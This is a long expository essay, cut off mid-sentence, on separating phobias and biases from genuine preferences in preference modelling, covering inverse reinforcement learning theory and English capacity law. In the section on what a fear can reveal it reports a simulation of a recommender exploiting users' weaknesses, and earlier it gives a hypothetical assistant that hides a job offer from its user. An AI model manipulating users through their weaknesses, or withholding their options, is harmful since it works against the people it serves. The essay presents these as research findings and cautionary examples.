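# Which irrational fears and biases should a model of someone's preferences leave out?

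## What the problem is and the terms it needs

A preference model describes what a person wants, based on their choices, statements or other evidence. Modellers use it to predict what the person will do, to advise them or to act for them. Economists build preference models when they estimate from ticket sales what travellers would pay for a faster railway. A judge builds a rough one to decide what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and a doctor may build a similar one during a short consultation. Software that ranks films or books journeys builds them for millions of people, mostly from what they click and buy. All these modellers face the same difficulty, because people act on fears they believe to be groundless and on habits of judgement they may or may not stand by. Some of what a person does therefore expresses what they value and some of it interferes with that, and there is no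 agreed test for telling the two apart.

### Four readings of one journey

A hypothetical traveller believes that flying is safe, and will quote the accident figures if a friend asks, but she is terrified of it. Her sister lives two hours away by air. The traveller visits her by train, which costs 400 euros and takes nine hours longer. An observer could model her avoidance of flying in at least four ways.

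She may have a preference against flying. She then minds being in an aeroplane for its own sake, as other people mind cold water or crowds, and her train ticket shows that avoiding it is worth at least 400 euros and nine hours to her.

She may have a false belief about how dangerous flying is. If so, she wants what most travellers want, to arrive alive, soon and cheaply, and her choices are sensible given her wrong estimate of the risk. But she says that flying is safe, so on this reading she must also hold a belief that she does not report, perhaps one she has only at the airport.

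Her avoidance may be a failure to do what she wants. She wants to fly and decides to, but the fear stops her at the gate, much as someone who means to get up at six stays in bed. In that case, the 400 euros are what the failure costs her and don't measure anything she values.

Or she may be escaping real distress. In that case, she objects to two hours of terror rather than to aeroplanes themselves, and the train is an effective but expensive way to avoid it.

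Suppose an employer offers her a job that pays 5,000 euros more a year and requires twelve flights like the one to her sister, with no train allowed. If she values her time at 20 euros an hour, the train journey cost her 580 euros in money and time, and twelve flights at that rate come to 6,960 euros. Suppose also that a free and harmless pill would permanently remove the fear.

| How an adviser reads her avoidance | Advice on the job, if there is no pill | Advice on the pill |
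|---|---|---|
| Preference against flying | Decline: the flights cost her more than the rise | Leave it: she would end up doing more of what she now wants to avoid |
| False belief about danger | Accept, once she has the right estimate of the risk | Little point: correct information should do the same work |
| Failure to carry out what she wants | Accept, and arrange help with boarding | Take it: she can then do what she already wanted to do |
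| Escape from real distress | Decline: the terror outweighs the rise | Take it, and then accept the job |

An adviser who interprets her avoidance as a preference would give the same advice about the job as one who interprets it as distress, but different advice about the pill. Interpreting it as a failure to act leads to the same advice about the pill as distress does, but the opposite advice about the job if no pill exists. Distress and failure to act can also both be present. She might decide when calm that the visit is worth two hours of terror and still turn back at the gate, in which case distress explains part of her avoidance and failure to act explains the rest.

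All four readings fit the ticket she bought, and all four predict another train ticket next year. A railway company that only wants to forecast demand doesn't need to know which is right, but an adviser or an AI system acting for her does. Researchers who infer preferences by computer split behaviour into the reward, which is what the person values, and the planner, which is how those values turn into action, errors included. The reward contains an aversion to aeroplanes on the preference reading and an aversion to terror on the distress reading. If she has a false belief or fails to act on what she wants, the fear belongs in the planner and her reward is that of an ordinary traveller. The modeller can't tell from the data which part the fear belongs in, and so has to add a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a preference.

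### What counts as a phobia

A phobia is a lasting, intense fear of a specific thing or situation that is out of proportion to the danger and leads the person to avoid it. The clinical definitions also include people who endure the thing instead of avoiding it. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Specific Phobia Comparison* (2016), from the US federal agency for mental health and substance abuse, lists the criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A specific object or situation almost always provokes marked fear at once, and the patient avoids it or endures it with intense fear, typically for six months or more. The fear is out of proportion to the actual danger and to the sociocultural context, it causes clinically significant distress or impairment, and no other disorder explains it better. The World Health Organization's definition, ICD-11's *6B03 Specific phobia*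 (2026), is much the same. It lists flying among its examples and requires the fear to last "at least several months".

The fourth edition of the American manual, DSM-IV, required that the person recognise the fear as excessive or unreasonable. DSM-5 requires instead that the fear be disproportionate, which someone other than the patient can judge. So a diagnosis today covers both the traveller, who thinks flying is safe, and a man who thinks it is very dangerous, although they need quite different preference models. DSM-IV also accepted "marked distress about having the phobia" as an alternative to interference with daily life, which was close to a test of whether the patient would rather not have the fear. DSM-5 refers only to the distress or impairment that the fear, anxiety or avoidance causes. A clinician can therefore apply every current criterion correctly and still not know whether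 the fear expresses something the patient values.

Phobias are common. In the largest cross-national survey, of 124,902 people, 7.4% of adults had had a specific phobia at some point in their lives and 5.5% had had one in the past twelve months (cited in Veale, Beeson and Papageorgiou, 2025, *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes*). Wardenaar, Lim, Al-Hamzawi and colleagues (2017) found a median age of onset of eight in the same survey data. Of the people with a phobia in the past year, 18.7% reported severe impairment and 23.1% had received any treatment. So the typical phobic adult whose choices are recorded in a dataset has had the fear since childhood and has never had help with it, and their avoidance will look very much like a settled taste.

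Veale and colleagues cite an American survey that found a 2.9% prevalence of flying phobia, with about four times as many people reporting some fear of flying. When they searched the records of a large London mental health trust, flying was the most common situational phobia among adults, with 112 cases. Clark and Rock (2016), in *Processes Contributing to the Maintenance of Flying Phobia*, report yearly figures from 2.5% to 40%. The low figures come from studies of clinical phobia and the high ones from studies that let people describe themselves as fearful. Clark and Rock add that roughly a third of the population feels some anxiety about flying, and that only a third of those people never fly. The rest still fly, so a modeller who looks for fear only in what people avoid will miss them.

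### Fear against belief

A recalcitrant fear is one that persists even though the person sincerely believes there is no danger. The traveller in the example has one by assumption. It is harder to establish whether real fearful flyers do, since their beliefs seem to depend on how one asks. The review *Aviophobia and its relationship to stress and epileptic-like symptoms* describes sufferers who often know their fear is irrational but still greatly overestimate the risk of harm.

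*Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* (Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock, 2016) compared 60 people who rated their flight anxiety at 8 or more out of 10 with 55 who rated it at 2 or less. Each participant imagined being alone in eight bad flying situations, such as a collision five minutes after take-off, and rated from 0 to 100% how likely each was to really happen. The fearful group's average was 42.5% and the calm group's was 13.1%. Yet an earlier study by Wilhelm and Roth, which asked impersonal questions such as how many people die in airline accidents, had found no difference between fearful and calm flyers. A person can apparently hold the ordinary view of how dangerous aviation is and still expect disaster on their own flight.

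That is some support for the false-belief reading, and it fits an older theory. Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, argued that a heightened expectation of harm creates and maintains phobias, though he allowed that people may also inherit tendencies to fear certain things. But the percentages may reflect how vividly people imagined each event rather than how likely they believed it was. Even the calm group's 13.1% is far too high for anything like a mid-air collision, and imagining an event is known to make it seem more likely. The fearful group also gave higher ratings to misfortunes unrelated to flying (20.6% against 10.8%), which suggests they were more pessimistic in general. No clinician had diagnosed anyone in the sample.

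Some fearful flyers are afraid of their own anxiety rather than a crash. Clark and Rock distinguish fears of external danger, such as accidents and bad weather, from fears that anxiety will lead to panic, loss of control or humiliation in front of strangers. Many patients do have panic attacks in the air, so someone who expects to panic on board may be right, and accident statistics are irrelevant to that expectation. That person's fear seems to fit the distress reading much better than the false-belief reading. Experience does not reliably cure the fear either, since many people remain badly distressed after several flights without incident.

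### Armstrong's three fears

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published a research agenda for combining one person's scattered and conflicting preferences into a single utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an AI system could act on. To decide how to treat gut-level fears, he compared three. People instinctively fear touching fire and don't want to lose that fear. They may also fear flying and wish they didn't. Fairground rides are extremely safe, and nobody wants to be crippled with fear at the thought of one, but nobody wants the ride to feel completely bland and safe either.

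A person endorses a fear if, on reflection, they want it to influence them, and disowns it if they want it not to. People endorse the fear of fire, many disown the fear of flying, and the rider partly endorses the thrill. These attitudes are meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have or act on. Armstrong proposed letting them raise or lower the weight of the responses they concern.

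The examples are useful even to someone who rejects that proposal, because they show that some simple rules fail. A modeller cannot leave out every automatic fear, since the fear of fire is as automatic as any. Sorting fears by the size of the danger also fails. It separates fire from flying, but it would leave out the fear people feel on the ride, which is safe, even though they go on the ride to feel afraid. The ride also shows that a filter which can only keep or delete a whole fear is too crude, because the rider wants a certain amount of fear, and only during the ride.

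Biases, which are systematic departures of choice or judgement from a stated standard of rationality, raise the same question. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, leads people to refuse a coin toss that would win them 110 euros or lose them 100, although the toss is favourable by the standard of expected money. The refusal is also a mistake only if it fails to serve what the person values. One person may dismiss her own refusal as timidity. Another may say that keeping what she has matters more to her than adding to it, and it is not obvious how the modeller could show that she is wrong. People with phobias, by contrast, have often already judged their fear to be mistaken.

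### Two errors, and what to keep

A modeller can make two opposite errors. One is to encode a phobia as a value. Suppose an AI assistant spends ten years arranging the traveller's life on the assumption that she prefers trains. It books trains, and it filters out the job that involves flying before she sees it. She does not complain, because every booking matches the last, and the growing record of train journeys seems to confirm the assumption. The assistant has drifted into accommodation, which means changing what one does so that another person can avoid what they fear or get reassurance about it. Her sister would also be accommodating her if the sister stopped inviting her and always made the trip instead.

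The opposite error is to discard a value as a phobia. A neighbour of the traveller also goes everywhere by train, but her reason is the emissions from flying. She also happens to be nervous in airports. An assistant that attributed her refusals to nerves would book her flights and might suggest exposure therapy, in which a person repeatedly meets the feared thing, without escaping, until the fear weakens. Veale and colleagues note that this is the recommended treatment for specific phobias, but it would not address her objection to the emissions. The traveller could also suffer from this error. If the distress reading is right and the assistant discards her distress along with her fear, she will spend two hours in terror on each flight it books.

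A response left out of the preferences can still be useful evidence. Even if the traveller's fear belongs entirely in the planner, the assistant needs it there to predict that she will not board, or that she will board and arrive unable to work. What would help her depends on what she fears, since someone who dreads engine failure needs different help from someone who dreads panicking in the aisle. She may also have another anxiety disorder. Clark and Rock cite evidence that up to 59% of people with a phobia of flying meet the criteria for one at some time in their lives. Occasionally, a frightened passenger has noticed a real problem. If she has flown calmly for years and balks at one particular airline, the assistant should look up its safety record before treating her reluctance as noise.

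## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a phobia from a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even a complete record of the traveller's behaviour would not be enough to decide between the four readings of her avoidance. An assistant could watch her for years and see what she does when the train costs 2,000 euros, when her sister falls ill, or when someone offers her the pill, and still not know which reading is correct.

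### Policies, planners and rewards

A policy is a full list of what a person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. The observer can therefore predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching.

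Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. So no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any reward function. Here are four pairs of planner and reward function that all put the traveller on the train.

| Planner | Reward for flying | Reward for the train | What an assistant serving that reward would arrange |
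|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | −1 | 0 | Trains for life |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | +1 | 0 | As many flights as possible |
| Indifferent: takes the train whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Rational, except that fear stops her boarding | +0.5 | 0 | Flights, with help at the gate |

The last row is the failure-to-act reading. The others are simple versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour. In their rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. If the traveller books a flight and turns back at the gate, she wanted to do both, and if she takes the pill, she wanted to take it. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is another action. When she says she wishes she could fly, the rational pair includes a reward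 for saying so. An observer who takes her statement as a report of what she wants is making an assumption about how her words relate to her wants, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the record of her behaviour.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. For instance, doubling every reward changes none of the person's choices, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen the person act in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward may remain even then, and it can be harmful. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function by which its conduct is at least half as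 bad as the worst possible. They see the result as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive an ought from an is without a further premise.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

Preferring simpler hypotheses, as scientists do because infinitely many theories fit any set of measurements, does not rule out the silly hypothesis that a traveller is anti-rational and longs for everything she avoids. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that has the policy can build any of the degenerate pairs in a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

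Simplicity also does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing both the rewards and the planner produces the same policy. A program that searches for the smallest number can be as short as one that searches for the largest, so there is little reason to expect the sensible version to be shorter.

The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give reasons for it, but do not prove it. A sensible pair has to specify how far the person falls short of their own values in every situation. If irrelevant numbers influence what the person will pay (anchoring), the pair must specify how strong the effect is for chocolate and how strong it is for wine. People make such judgements using their own culture and history, which the policy of the person they are judging does not contain. Philosophers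 and economists have also looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

A sceptic can answer that this only shows the sensible pair to be complicated, and behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like wants and something like planning, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. Physicists likewise trust simplicity to find the laws of nature, although they could always put all the complexity into the initial conditions. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't refute the one-line theorem. It also assumes that brains divide neatly into wants and planning, which they may not. Even if they do, simplicity looks like a poor guide to phobias, because a modeller who always prefers the shorter account will tend to record them as tastes. For the traveller, "she hates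 flying" is shorter than "she would like to fly, believes it is safe, and has a fear that overrides both at the gate".

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put the argument in terms of information instead. They write H for entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers an observer needs, on average, to remove their uncertainty. With R for the reward, p for the planner and π for the policy, their claim is that H(R, p) > H(π). The reason is that the planner and the reward together fix the policy, so

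H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the pair that remains when the observer knows the policy. Suppose the four readings of the traveller are equally likely and all lead to the same policy. The observer then has no uncertainty about what she will do, but still needs two yes-or-no answers to find out why. Those two bits have to come from somewhere other than her behaviour. The inequality fails only for an observer who has decided in advance that each policy has just one possible explanation, and that decision would itself be a normative assumption.

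### Inferring preferences and errors together

Much of the early work in this field assumed that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that many errors are systematic. Under the earlier assumption, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit appears to value smoking. Evans and his colleagues wrote a program that allowed for false beliefs and temptation as well as random slips, and inferred these jointly with the person's preferences.

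One study modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k measures impatience. With k = 1, a person takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. The study's program analysed the routes of simulated agents through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A naive agent, who does not foresee their own impatience, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route but goes into a donut store on the way. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe.

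Since the agents were imaginary, Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe rated several explanations of its latest walk. The explanations they rated highest were that the agent gave in to temptation on the naive route and avoided it on the sophisticated one. In the second, 31 people explained one walk and 40 the other in their own words, knowing nothing about the agent's tastes or beliefs. They mostly mentioned plain preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing that the noodle shop was closed, and mentioned temptation less often. The program also ranked these three explanations highest. In the third, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut store twice and the cafe once. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 59%, and 54% of the judges thought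 it did, with a margin of error of 7 points. A version of the program that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Because the judges were almost evenly split, the third experiment is better evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they agree on what the choices mean.

The program could detect temptation only because Evans and colleagues had included it among the possible errors. They had also decided that the undiscounted value of a meal is what the agent really wants. Suppose the terror of boarding is worth −10 to the traveller and the visit, one step later, is worth +15, with k = 1. Thirty steps ahead, the flight is worth −10/31 + 15/32, or about +0.15, so she books it. At the gate it is worth −10 + 15/2, or −2.5, so she turns back. The program would conclude that she wants to fly, because the undiscounted total is +5. Someone who trusted her choice at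 the gate more than her decision to book could conclude from the same two actions that she doesn't want to fly.

Evans later told Tucker Davey, in the interview *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), that it is difficult or even impossible in general to tell which actions come from values and which from biases. His example was a person who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead. That person may be biased, or may value living for the moment.

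### What a fear can reveal

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how wrong assumptions about a person's irrationality affect estimates of their rewards. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion, because they would have had no independent record of real people's true rewards to check the estimates against. A program estimated each simulated person's reward from their behaviour. When it wrongly treated a systematically irrational person as rational apart from random slips, its estimate could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guesses. When it assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength, it did much better in many cases.

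They also found that irrational people can be more informative than rational ones, if the observer models them correctly. For every kind of irrationality except their version of loss aversion, there was some strength at which the program learned more than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible reward settings, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching them revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Watching them provided about half of the possible information.

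A phobia could be informative for the same reason. A calm flyer who goes to a wedding, a conference and a beach reveals little about which of them matters most to him. Suppose the traveller flies to her sister's wedding, which she can't reach by train, and to nothing else all year. If the modeller knows that she would pay 2,000 euros to avoid the terror of the journey, he can infer that the wedding was worth more than that to her. For this inference, the model has to include the phobia as an obstacle of known size, but not as one of her preferences. A modeller who assumed she was calm and rational would instead conclude from the trips she missed that she cares little for beaches or her career.

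Chan and colleagues gave their program a large advantage by supplying the correct model of each simulated person. Nobody can supply an assistant with such a model of the traveller, and the assistant cannot work it out from her behaviour alone. Their results also come from small artificial worlds and one driving task, so we still don't know how much real fears would reveal.

A good model of someone's fears would also make it easier to exploit them. A railway company with a detailed model of the traveller's phobia, for example, would know which weather report to show her before she books. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos each day for a user who has five tastes and five weaknesses for tricks such as cliffhangers. When the system used a model of both and aimed only to have users finish the video, they did so about 77% of the time, but scored around −2.4 on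 a scale where zero means doing something else with the time. When it picked the video each user would like best, users finished only 46% of the time but scored around +3. The exact scores depend on how Gorman and Armstrong valued the users' time. They concluded that it is safer for an AI system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and deduce the values from behaviour.

### Work since 2025

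Recent research in more realistic settings still needs added assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and machine learning researchers use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. They report that in both fields several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and that researchers usually assume people maximise expected reward. That assumption can work well in practice. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what drivers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But in such data, a driver who takes a longer route because bridges terrify her would look much like one who prefers that route. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the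 technique recovers the total value a person puts on an outcome but not the separate parts that produced it.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar result for people who learn from experience but misperceive it at a fixed rate. Suppose 80% of an airline's flights are pleasant and a passenger registers a quarter of the pleasant ones as unpleasant. She will choose exactly like a passenger who starts with the same expectations and perceives flights accurately, but whose airline is pleasant 60% of the time. Classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained on thousands of simulated histories distinguished biased users from unbiased ones no better than chance.

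They then let the observer make an option fail on purpose. This worked for confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already expect. Unbiased users gave up the failing option while biased users stuck with it, and 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate them reliably. The method would reveal nothing about the airline passenger, because she perceives bad flights accurately. Biechy and colleagues also want to strictly ban fabricating outcomes for real users. Even a successful test would show only that a person learns badly from experience, and someone can learn well from flying and still dislike it.

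*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still finding out what suits them. It proves that if the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the best option but not how much better it is than the others. With a more specific assumption about how choices follow from estimated values, the observer can recover the relative values too. Both assumptions imply that errors fade as the person learns. If a phobia began at age eight and the person has arranged their life around it, it may never fade, and either method would then eventually count it as a preference.

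*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) openly builds the normative assumption into its method. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and reduced the influence of the suspect ones. Even when biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one in the training data, the resulting chatbot favoured unbiased answers more often than one trained without the correction. The standard for an unbiased answer came from two sets of test questions that identify a bias and an answer free of it. Probability puzzles have uncontroversial answers, since a woman cannot be more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller,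 but nobody could write an answer key for whether the traveller should take the train.

### The reply from shared human judgement

People seem to tell errors from wants without any theory. Almost everyone agrees that drink makes people less rational, and the traveller's friends would readily call her fear irrational. If people can do this by watching each other, it is natural to think that a machine could learn to do the same.

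Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. People who reach the same verdict on the same behaviour must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A developer could use this agreement to supply the missing premise, by telling the system to treat human judgements, or the findings of psychology, as roughly correct instead of writing out every rule about what counts as a mistake. That instruction would itself be a normative assumption, and probably a fairly good one for ordinary cases.

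People's judgments about what is rational would be a less reliable guide where they disagree, and Armstrong and Mindermann collect several examples. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and their answers differed. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also alter how people describe their own values. Even wide agreement can be wrong, since psychologists discovered many biases only recently and people are still partly blind to their own.

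The traveller's friends may all call her fear irrational and still disagree about whether she should take the job, because one attributes her avoidance to distress and another to a failure to act. Agreeing that the fear is irrational doesn't settle which of them is right. They might learn more from evidence about her brain than from her behaviour, but they would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something.

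So the modeller has to add an assumption, and its wording matters. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of an instruction to remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. This would not remove the traveller's phobia, because she is fully conscious of it. An instruction to follow what she says when calm would remove it, but only because the modeller has already decided that she expresses her own preferences when calm and not when frightened.

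## The view that every choice counts if the person was able to choose

A modeller could make the modest assumption that a person's choices count because she made them, whatever her motives, unless she was unable to choose. Someone who holds this view does not divide fears into sensible and silly ones. A doctor or an AI assistant only has to establish that the person could choose, and then accepts her choices. Some economists and the English courts have defended versions of this view, for different reasons.

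### The case for leaving choices unsorted

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer defended basing economics on choices rather than on evidence about the brain. In standard economics, "she prefers the train" means "she takes the train when she could fly". A brain scan that shows fear does not contradict this, because the statement is not about her brain. Pesendorfer explains in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* that economists can still extend the usual analysis of choices to study influences they have often ignored. The Noahpinion blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out that Gul and Pesendorfer also accept that psychological research can be useful to economists.

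This approach avoids the problem of the four readings, because an economist who defines preference as choice makes no claim about why the traveller chose her ticket. A critic at Econlib (2006) agreed that a discovery about cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objected that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. The objection has some force for an adviser, because if the traveller asks her assistant whether to take the job that involves flying, she wants to know more than what she would do without advice.

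Robert Sugden, an economist who has spent much of his career on inconsistencies in people's choices, has a different argument. In *The Community of Advantage*, he tries to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics, according to Collins's review, *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*. A contractarian asks what arrangements each person could accept from their own point of view, instead of what a benevolent planner would do for them. Sugden argues that people have reason to want opportunities, meaning the chance to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, and that they can benefit from these even if their wants are inconsistent. If the traveller is too frightened to fly in March but brave enough in June, a market that sells both train and plane tickets serves her both times, and nobody has to decide which choice reflected her true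 preference. This argument is more useful to someone designing a market or a menu than to an assistant that has to pick one ticket for her when it can't ask her.

English law protects refusals of medical treatment whether or not the reasons are good. Doctors who physically treat a patient without consent generally commit a crime and a civil wrong. In *Re MB* (1997), the Court of Appeal judges confirmed that a competent woman may refuse "for rational or irrational reasons or for no reason at all", even if she or her unborn child will die. They defined an irrational decision as one so contrary to logic or accepted morals that no sensible person could have reached it. They accepted that a woman might later regret the outcome, but thought that overriding her would still be an unwarranted invasion of her right to decide.

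These arguments share the practical advantage that nobody has to be trusted to recognise an irrational motive. The traveller's neighbour avoids flying because of the emissions and is also nervous in airports, but an adviser can't discount her choice by mistaking her principles for nerves. Nor can doctors discount a patient's choice because they find her religion absurd. But a rule that counts every choice needs some way to handle a frightened person who chooses one thing at noon and the opposite at nine.

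### Re MB

MB was about 23, had one child and was frightened of needles. She first attended an antenatal clinic in December 1996, when she was about 33 weeks pregnant, and refused to give blood. She missed three appointments in January and refused again on 3 February. On 13 February the obstetrician found that the baby was lying feet first. When her waters broke, the umbilical cord might slip down and cut off the baby's blood supply, causing death or brain damage. The hospital put the risk to the child at 50%, with little physical danger to MB, and the obstetrician recommended a caesarean. The alternative he had used earlier in his career was a vaginal birth with an epidural, which also needed a needle.

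| February 1997 | What the staff proposed | What MB did |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | A caesarean, after explaining the risk | Agreed |
| 14th | Blood samples before the operation | Signed the consent form, but refused the samples twice |
| 15th | Blood samples again | Asked for the caesarean, and asked again with her partner that evening |
| 16th | A tube in a vein for the anaesthetic | Signed a second form, then refused the tube; the staff cancelled the operation |
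| 16th, later | Gas through a mask, with no injection | Eventually agreed |
| 18th, about 1 pm | The mask, after a full account of its risks | Refused the caesarean |
| 18th, about 7 pm | The operation, in a talk with her family doctor | Agreed, if she neither saw nor felt a needle and had no drip, and no catheter afterwards |
| 18th, soon after 8 pm | The operation, in an interview with a psychiatrist | Agreed |
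| 18th, 9 pm | The mask, in the operating theatre | Got on the table, pushed the mask away and refused |

By that evening she was having regular contractions. At 9.25 pm the hospital applied to the High Court, and half an hour later Mr Justice Hollis declared that the doctors could lawfully operate, using needles and reasonable force if necessary. MB told her barrister to appeal. Three judges heard the appeal at 11 pm and dismissed it at about one in the morning, but did not give their reasons until March. A few hours later MB signed another consent form and cooperated fully with the anaesthetic. Nobody used force, and the obstetrician delivered a healthy boy.

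The psychiatrist, called Dr F in the judgment, met MB for the first time that night. He described her as a naive, frightened young woman with no psychiatric disorder, although he also called needle phobia an abnormal mental condition. He had no doubt that, away from the procedure, she understood the need for the caesarean and consented to it. She listened with interest while the midwife described where the surgeon would cut. But in the theatre, he thought, she could not weigh information and make a choice, because she could think only of the needle or mask. He said a person might go on refusing for some time after such a panic. He expected her to suffer significant long-term harm if the child died or was born disabled, but no lasting harm from an injection given despite her resistance.

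The Court of Appeal concluded that MB had been temporarily incompetent. She wanted the operation and objected only to the prick of the anaesthetist's needle, and at the moment of panic she was "incapable of making a decision at all". The doctors could therefore act in her best interests, which the judges did not limit to her medical interests. The judges relied on her wish for a living child and on Dr F's prediction of harm to her, but refused to weigh the interests of the fetus against hers. If she had been competent, the doctors could only have tried to persuade her, whatever the danger to the child.

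### Fear as a reason and fear that disables choice

The judges in Re MB started from a test that Mr Justice Thorpe had used in 1993 in Re C, where a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his leg. To have capacity under that test, a patient must be able to take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. Thorpe found that the man could do all three and upheld his refusal. The judges in Re MB restated this as a two-part test, under which a patient lacks capacity if some impairment or disturbance of mental functioning leaves her unable to understand and retain the relevant information, or unable to use it and weigh it. The judges treated belief as part of the weighing, because a phobia may keep a patient from believing what the doctors say.

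On this test, a fear still counts even if it is strong or exaggerates the danger. The court said that fear of an operation may be a rational reason to refuse it, but that fear may also paralyse the will and so destroy the capacity to decide. A patient who has heard the odds and says "I am too afraid of dying on the table" has used her fear as a reason, while a patient who can think of nothing except the approaching needle has not. Panic and irrationality may be evidence of incapacity, but they don't amount to it. The judges asked for careful scrutiny of the evidence in each case, because patients may refuse in the same words whether or not they are able to decide.

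In December 1996, Mr Justice Kirkwood had reached the same result in Re L. L was in her twenties, had been in obstructed labour for hours and wanted her baby to live, but could not consent to a needle. Without an operation the fetus would die, and carrying a dead fetus would endanger her health. Kirkwood found that her extreme phobia was an involuntary compulsion that left her unable to weigh what the doctors told her. He allowed the hospital to operate in her best interests, and Hollis relied on his decision when he ruled on MB.

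The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now defines capacity in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity to make a decision if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, they cannot understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate their decision. Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks it. The Act does not separately require the patient to believe the information. In *Needle phobia*, a note on the law for hospital staff, Wheeler (2016) expects that an emergency application to the High Court would still end much as the two obstetric cases did. He advises doctors to anticipate the loss of capacity in planned treatment and agree a solution with the patient beforehand.

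Judges continue to insist on the presumption of capacity. In Macpherson v Sunderland City Council, decided in May 2025, the Court of Protection found that a woman with strongly held views had capacity to conduct her own appeal. The Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection case update* (2025) quotes the court's warning against treating such views as evidence of incapacity. Karim and Hurst report in *Presumption of capacity* that the court also gave limited weight to experts who had assessed her only on paper. Chambers' *Re W* describes a case three months later in which the court found that a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability had capacity to marry, though others might think her choices unwise. Illness can still defeat the presumption, and the UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) reports a case that raised the question of whether anorexia did so.

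### When one person's choices conflict

An economist might hope to respect MB's choices without asking a psychiatrist about her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a rule for people whose choices conflict. An option x is better for someone than an option y if they never choose y when x is available. They describe each occasion by the set of options X and a condition d, such as the time of day or the way a form presents the options, which may affect the choice but which the adviser does not count as part of what the person gets. C(X, d) is whatever the person is willing to choose on that occasion, and G is the collection of occasions the adviser takes guidance from. Then

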